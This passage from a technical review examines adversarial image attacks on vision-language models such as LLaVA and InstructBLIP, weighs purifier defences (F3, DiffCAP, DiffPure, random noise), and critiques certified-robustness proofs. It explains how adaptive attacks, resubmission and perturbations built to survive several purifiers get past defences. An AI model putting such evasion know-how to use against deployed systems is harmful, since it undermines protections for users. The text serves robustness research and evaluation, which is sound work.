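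Two other results allow a rough estimate of LLaVA's score with F3 under a fixed attack at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues ran a fixed AutoAttack at 8/255 on InstructBLIP, which scores almost the same as LLaVA on original pictures, and F3 restored its score to 60.80. Chen and colleagues tested F3 on LLaVA-1.5 7B with their own fixed attacks and measured 58.6% at 4/255 and 50.3% at 16/255. Linear interpolation between these scores gives about 56% at 8/255. Their score at 16/255 is 4.6 points lower than Zhang and colleagues' score, and adding this difference raises the estimate to about 60.5%.

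Both estimates are very close to the 60.23 that F3 scored under the adaptive attack. They come from different models and images, so they could be off by several points. Still, it is most likely that the adaptive attack did about as much damage as a fixed attack would have, and that knowing how F3 works barely helped the attacker.

Either F3 is hard to attack or the attack was too weak. Zhang and colleagues cut the attack to 20 steps with 10 runs each, a tenth of the standard effort. They describe the averaging but not how the attack obtained a gradient through F3, which applies a sign function to a gradient of its own. A sign function has a slope of zero almost everywhere. If the software treated F3's correction as a constant, the attacker was in effect using the identity matrix again.

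Their captioning results suggest that the attack was too weak to be a good test of any defence. Under what they describe as adaptive attacks on COCO, the model with no defence kept almost two thirds of its CIDEr score, which fell from 154.5 to 99.5. F3 raised it to 116.5. The fixed attack by Fu and colleagues lowered LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 4.0 with a budget of only 2/255.

A weak adaptive attack can also distort the ranking of defences. In the adaptive test on LLaVA-1.5 7B, enlarging the picture with a super-resolution network scored 26.56, JPEG compression 33.02, and random resizing and padding 43.08, all far below F3's 60.23. Some of F3's lead may be real, but if gradients are harder for an attack to compute through F3 than through resizing, F3 will score higher even if the two defences are equally fragile.

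SmoothShift's defence-aware test gives some idea of how much gradient quality matters. Most of its filters, shifts and rotations have exact derivatives. Chen and colleagues used these and approximated only one hard selection step, in a filter that averages similar pixels. At each step, the attack averaged over several random configurations of the defence. On TextVQA, this partly circumvented SmoothShift. Averaging over more configurations generally lowered accuracy further, but accuracy stayed above the undefended model's. An adaptive attack should do more damage with better gradients and more computing time, as this one did. The tests of DiffCAP and F3 would be more convincing if their developers had kept adding steps and runs until the scores stopped falling.

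### Whether random noise is a defence

The simplest purifier adds random noise to the picture without removing it afterwards. Malik and colleagues tested this on an ordinary LLaVA against their strong attack, which uses several reference answers. The noise raised captioning and question-answering scores from near zero to levels comparable with models whose encoders had been trained on attacked pictures. It lowered scores on unattacked pictures only slightly.

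Malik and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew that the user would add noise. This attacker averaged the loss over several noisy copies of the picture, using a noise range that covered the user's. Most of the gains from adding noise remained. However, the researchers say that these gains do not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and they recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers who lack that knowledge.

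An attacker who knows about the denoiser could gain a further advantage by averaging more thoroughly over the noise or by knowing the noise itself. Gradient approximation would not help, since added noise has an exact gradient, with each one-level increase in a pixel raising the noisy pixel by one level. An attacker who could predict the exact noise would be attacking an undefended model that receives grainy pictures. The defence therefore depends on fresh, unpredictable noise for every picture.

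Zhang and colleagues, who developed F3, found almost the opposite in their tests on InstructBLIP. Random noise of up to 16/255 didn't help at all, and noise of up to 32/255 recovered only about six points. The attacker knew nothing about the noise, which should have made defence easier than in the test by Malik and colleagues.

The size of the attacker's changes is a plausible explanation. Malik and colleagues capped them at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no cap, and penalized large changes with a weight of only 0.005. The attack took 50 steps of 0.01. If those steps are on a scale from 0 to 1, it could in principle have moved a pixel value by half the brightness range, and noise of 16/255 can't mask changes that large.

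F3's own results fit this. With its weakest correction, of up to 8/255, F3 recovered 22% of the points lost to the Carlini–Wagner attack. With the same correction, model and questions, it recovered 53% of the points lost to projected gradient descent and 49% of those lost to AutoAttack, both capped at 8/255.

The type of attack changed along with the size, and it might also matter. Chen and colleagues found that attacks grow stronger when the attacker refines them with more and smaller steps, and they suspect that this refinement also makes a perturbation fragile. The staged attack by Malik and colleagues was very finely refined, while the Carlini–Wagner attack used coarse steps of constant size. However, Malik and colleagues also ran a Carlini–Wagner attack with the cap at 8/255 against their most robust model, and the result was similar to that of their usual attack. That test involved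 no added noise, but it slightly favours size over type as the explanation.

The noise level may also explain part of the difference. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, noise had no effect until it reached 32/255, the highest level they tried, so stronger noise might have helped more. The models also differed in that LLaVA passes hundreds of patch vectors to its language model, whereas InstructBLIP condenses the image into 32 tokens.

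Finally, the two studies started from different scores. The staged attack left LLaVA at zero on VQAv2, well below the image-free baseline, so noise could restore many correct guesses just by disrupting the attack. The best robust model in that study averaged only about 30% on the four question-answering datasets under the strong attack, so reaching a similar score isn't evidence that the model can process the picture properly again. InstructBLIP started at 24.88, so it had fewer correct guesses to recover. But guessing can't explain the gain in captioning, so the noise must have restored some of the picture's content.

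Adding uniform noise to the AutoAttack images that Zhang and colleagues already made for InstructBLIP would help show whether the attacks or the models explain the different results. If noise of 16/255 helped, the size or type of the attack would be responsible. If it didn't, the difference between the models would become the most likely explanation.

### Keeping the purifier secret

A company that puts a purifier in front of its model doesn't have to announce it. If attackers don't know about the purifier, a fixed attack is the realistic test, because an adaptive attack depends on knowledge they don't have. Malik and colleagues take roughly this view of noise. The view is reasonable for images that were made to attack a public model and later turn up elsewhere.

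An attacker who knows the method can also be less effective if they don't know its details. Chen and colleagues computed attacks against a defence that shifts the picture by a certain number of pixels, then tested them with the same shift and with different ones. The attacks were most effective when the shifts matched and were usually weaker when they didn't.

A purifier's method is hard to keep secret for long. Only a few methods are well known, and Fu and colleagues have published the code for DiffCAP. An attacker can guess the method, or can design a perturbation to withstand several kinds of processing at once, as Lin and colleagues did without knowing which purifier would be used. *PureProof* (CVPR 2026) reports that its targeted attack consistently outperformed earlier attacks against diffusion purifiers on open and commercial vision-language models.

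Attackers can also try many times and need only one success. If 2% of an attacker's pictures get past a secret purifier, posting 100 of them gives an 87% chance that at least one does, assuming that the attempts are independent. A tester who reports only the purifier's 98% accuracy per picture would therefore understate the attacker's chance of getting through.

Assuming that the random draws stay secret is much easier to justify than assuming that the method does. Cryptographers likewise assume that an opponent knows the algorithm but not the key, because a key is easy to replace. A purifier can easily draw new noise or a new shift for every picture, whereas replacing a leaked method means building and testing another one. The adaptive attacks on DiffCAP, F3 and SmoothShift average over the draws instead of assuming that the attacker knows them. A fresh draw still gives the attacker another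 chance. A perturbation that gets through on 10% of draws has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten submissions, so a service that lets people resubmit the same picture should either limit the attempts or reuse the first draw for that picture.

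## What mathematical guarantees cover

When an adaptive attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A mathematical guarantee covers every attack up to a certain size, including those no one has thought of yet. Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate, and the size it covers the certified radius. Certificates exist for vision-language models, but they cover much smaller attacks than those used in purifier tests, and most guarantee something other than a correct answer.

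### Randomized smoothing

Most certificates come from randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of a picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this vote can withstand. Suppose the noise on each pixel value has standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the top label to a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p_B. The vote then stays the same for every change δ with

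‖δ‖₂ < (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The formula works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that the shares p_A and p_B can't change much. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.73.

This radius is a Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Purifier tests usually cap the change to each value instead. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attack that changes each of them by 4/255 has length

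(4/255) · √150,528 = 6.1

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with an L2 norm below 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, moves each pixel value by about a third of one brightness level, while the attack at 4/255 can move each value by up to four levels.

More noise (a higher σ) gives a larger radius as long as the classifier still recognises the picture. Sampling also limits the radius, because a tester can only estimate p_A. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% sure only that p_A is above 0.9993, which caps the radius at 3.2σ. Covering a length of 6.1 would require σ to be at least 1.9, almost twice the difference between black and white.

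A certificate also doesn't make the vote correct. If the vote on the original picture is wrong, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label for every attacked version. The 49% therefore includes only pictures whose label is both correct and certified.

### DiffPure's argument

Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked pictures become harder to tell apart as DiffPure adds noise, but the proof doesn't establish how much noise is enough. On the −1 to 1 scale that diffusion models use, the length of the attack doubles to 12.2. At t = 0.15, DiffPure's setting for ImageNet, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.52 relative to the picture. That is far more than the attacker's change to any single pixel value, but the attack's total length is 23 times the standard deviation of the noise along its direction. Someone who knew both the original and the attacked version could therefore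 tell almost every time which one the noise had been added to.

The proof for DiffPure by Nie and colleagues compares whole collections of pictures, but a user submits one picture at a time, and a single picture and its attacked version may overlap less than the collections do. DiffPure probably works because the denoiser and the model aren't tuned to detect the attacker's pattern. The proof doesn't establish this property of the networks.

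### DiffCAP's recovery theorem

Fu and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to the first half of DiffCAP, which adds noise. Their first theorem has four premises:

1. A classifier gives every picture one of a fixed set of labels.
2. Multiplying all pixel values by the same positive number doesn't change the label. (The diffusion process fades the picture as it adds noise.)
3. At every noise level from t = 0 to t = 1, noisy copies of the original picture get the original label with probability at least p₁, and any other label with probability at most p₂, which is smaller than p₁.
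4. The noise schedule β rises linearly from β_min to β_max, and β_min is at least M, where

M = ln(1 + [2‖δ‖₂ / (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))]²)

The conclusion is that the original label is also the most likely one for noisy copies of the attacked picture from this time onwards:

t_min = 2M / (√(β_min² + 2(β_max − β_min)M) + β_min)

The third premise is very hard to meet because the picture is almost entirely noise by t = 1. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, for example, the classifier would have to answer "dog" for at least 90% of the noisy copies of a dog photograph and at most 5% of those of a cat photograph. With noise of standard deviation σ, the two probabilities can differ by at most 2Φ(D/2σ) − 1, where D is the distance between the photographs. At t = 1, σ is about 152, so the root-mean-square difference between the photographs would have to be at least about 56% of the full brightness range. Few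 pairs of photographs differ that much, although a black picture and a white one do. Choosing probabilities closer together makes the premise easier to meet but raises t_min.

The proof needs the third premise only at the time the noise stops, so this problem can be fixed. The required amount of noise is a bigger problem. Fu and colleagues give no worked example, so the figures in this table are calculated from their formulas and noise schedule (β_min = 0.1, β_max = 20), again assuming probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05.

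| | Scale 0 to 1 | Scale −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an attack at 4/255 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| M | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Required time t_min | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Length covered at t = 0.075 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The second column is more realistic because diffusion models normally use that scale, but both columns lead to the same conclusion. Fu and colleagues report that DiffCAP usually stops well before t = 0.075, the time they used for DiffPure. Even at t = 0.075, the theorem covers only attacks 16 to 32 times shorter than one at 4/255. Covering the full attack at that time would require wrong labels to be rarer than one in 10¹²⁰, which no amount of sampling could confirm. At t_min, the noise is about four times as large as the difference between black and white, and the classifier would still have to be right 90% of the time.

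The fourth premise also fails, since β_min is 0.1 and M is at least 2.9. This matters less, because the premise is stricter than necessary. It is meant to ensure that t_min is no later than 1, which only requires M to be at most 10.05, the average of β_min and β_max.

Even if every premise held, the theorem would cover only the most likely label of the noisy picture, not the model's answer to one denoised copy. Fu and colleagues expect the diffusion model to recover the clean picture at this point, but they don't prove it.

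### Why embeddings settle

The second theorem is meant to justify DiffCAP's stopping rule. It limits the expected change in the encoder's output over a short time δ to a multiple of

L · δ · β(t) · √(α(t) / (1 − α(t)))

L limits how strongly the encoder reacts to a change in the picture, and α is the quantity from the diffusion formula. Fu and colleagues prove that this limit always falls as t grows, but with their schedule it falls by only about 3% between t = 0.02 and t = 0.07, because the rise in β almost cancels the fall in the square root. They also assume a finite L only from t_min onwards, long after DiffCAP normally stops.

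DiffCAP's theorem doesn't compare attacked pictures with clean ones. Its limit applies equally to both, so a stable embedding doesn't prove that the attack has lost its effect. The evidence for the stopping rule is therefore DiffCAP's measured accuracy, and Fu and colleagues' description of the method as "theoretically inspired" is about right.

### From labels to answers

Fu and colleagues argue that their first theorem extends to visual question answering. When a model such as LLaVA is prompted to choose from numbered options, it acts as a classifier, so the theorem applies if its premises hold. For open-ended answers, they claim only that stable embeddings are necessary for robust text.

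A model doesn't need stable embeddings to keep its answer, since quite different embeddings can produce the same one. Stability isn't sufficient either. CLIPure stabilises CLIP's summary vector, but LLaVA still answered almost every question about attacked images wrongly.

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) describes a certificate for multiple-choice questions about medical images. The method runs the model on many noisy copies of the image, extracts the final answer from each reply and takes a vote. The certificate covers the chosen answer but not the reasoning before it, which could change under attack. The results tables give accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack, which is 84.45% for the best model and about 25% for models fine-tuned only on clean images, but they do not give certified radii. The paper describes certification as requiring a lot of computation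 for large models.

When a model answers in free text, different wordings of the same answer split the vote. If 40% of noisy copies lead to "white", 35% to "off-white" and 25% to "blue", the certified radius is only 0.07σ. Counting "white" and "off-white" as the same answer raises it to 0.67σ.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, have a second language model sort the answers into groups. The groups can be answers with the same meaning, commands for a robot, or harmful and harmless replies. The second model makes mistakes, so they correct for its error rate e. If the second model puts at least a share q of the replies in a group, the true share is at least

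(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

They prove this for two groups and call the extension to more groups straightforward. If e is unknown but below one half, and q is above one half, q itself is a safe lower limit.

However, the proof assumes that the second model mistakes harmful replies for harmless ones as often as the reverse. Suppose 55% of the replies are harmful, and the second model labels a fifth of those harmless but never labels a harmless reply harmful. It will count 56% of all replies as harmless, so the method could certify "harmless" although most replies are harmful. A safety classifier could easily have such a bias.

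Seferis and colleagues tested only the harmful-or-harmless version, using LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5. With 100 noisy copies, they obtained about half the radius that 10,000 copies gave. Each certificate took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with about 38 seconds for 1,000 copies. The certificate covers only the majority of replies, so if 90% are harmless, a user who receives one reply still has a 10% chance of a harmful one. A model that refused every request would also get a perfect certificate.

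### Certified features

In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) certify the encoder's output instead of the model's answer. They average the encoder's features over noisy copies of the picture and guarantee a minimum cosine similarity to the original features. A small denoising network before the encoder and a second network after it make the features more stable. With noise of σ = 0.5, these additions raised the average certified radius for a similarity of at least 0.5 from 0.10 to 0.46 for CLIP, and from 0.13 to 0.51 for SigLIP 2, a newer encoder.

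For most pictures, a better proof couldn't extend this guarantee to attacks of the size used in purifier tests. When Xia and colleagues attacked the protected CLIP encoder with changes of length 8, the similarity stayed above 0.5 for only 5.4% of pictures. For the rest, any guarantee that the similarity stays above 0.5 under changes of that length would be false.

A similarity of 0.5 is also a poor guide to whether the model can still describe the picture. Xia and colleagues tested captioning in LLaVA-1.5 with TeCoA, an existing encoder trained on attacked pictures. Under one attack, similarity averaged 0.61, but only 17% of captions were acceptable, compared with 76% without an attack.

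Heavy noise lowers accuracy on unattacked photographs. When Xia and colleagues used the protected CLIP encoder to match these photographs with captions, accuracy fell from 56.1% before smoothing to 26.8% with σ = 0.5. DiffCAP's first theorem requires noise about eight times as large.

Xia and colleagues did not certify the whole model because they considered it too difficult and computationally demanding. Jain and colleagues write that certificates suit single perception components, but that certifying how a model combines image and text, and the answer it generates, remains challenging. Xia and colleagues' results for visual question answering therefore come from ordinary attack tests. On 100 multiple-choice science questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 54% on the original pictures, 22% to 31% under three attacks at 16/255, and 43% to 47% with the smoothed encoder. The perturbations in those attacks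 can be about 50 times the average certified radius.

### Certifying the score

In a test with an answer key, there is a more direct approach that needs neither a second language model nor a vote. The theorem by Xia and colleagues relies on a property of Gaussian noise that holds for any score between 0 and 1, and the VQA score is such a score. If a question's average score over many noisy runs on the original picture is S, then for every attack of length r or less,

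average score on the attacked picture ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ)

The runs can include a denoiser, provided the amount of noise is fixed in advance, as it is in DiffPure but not in DiffCAP. A tester could calculate this limit for each question and average the results to get a guaranteed VQA score for DiffPure and LLaVA together, with free-form answers.

The guarantee would still cover only tiny attacks. Suppose S is 0.9 for a question about a 224-by-224-pixel picture, with DiffPure at t = 0.15. If the attacker can change each pixel value by up to a tenth of a brightness level, the guaranteed score is 0.76. At a quarter of a level it falls to 0.43, and at four levels, the usual limit of 4/255, it is practically zero.
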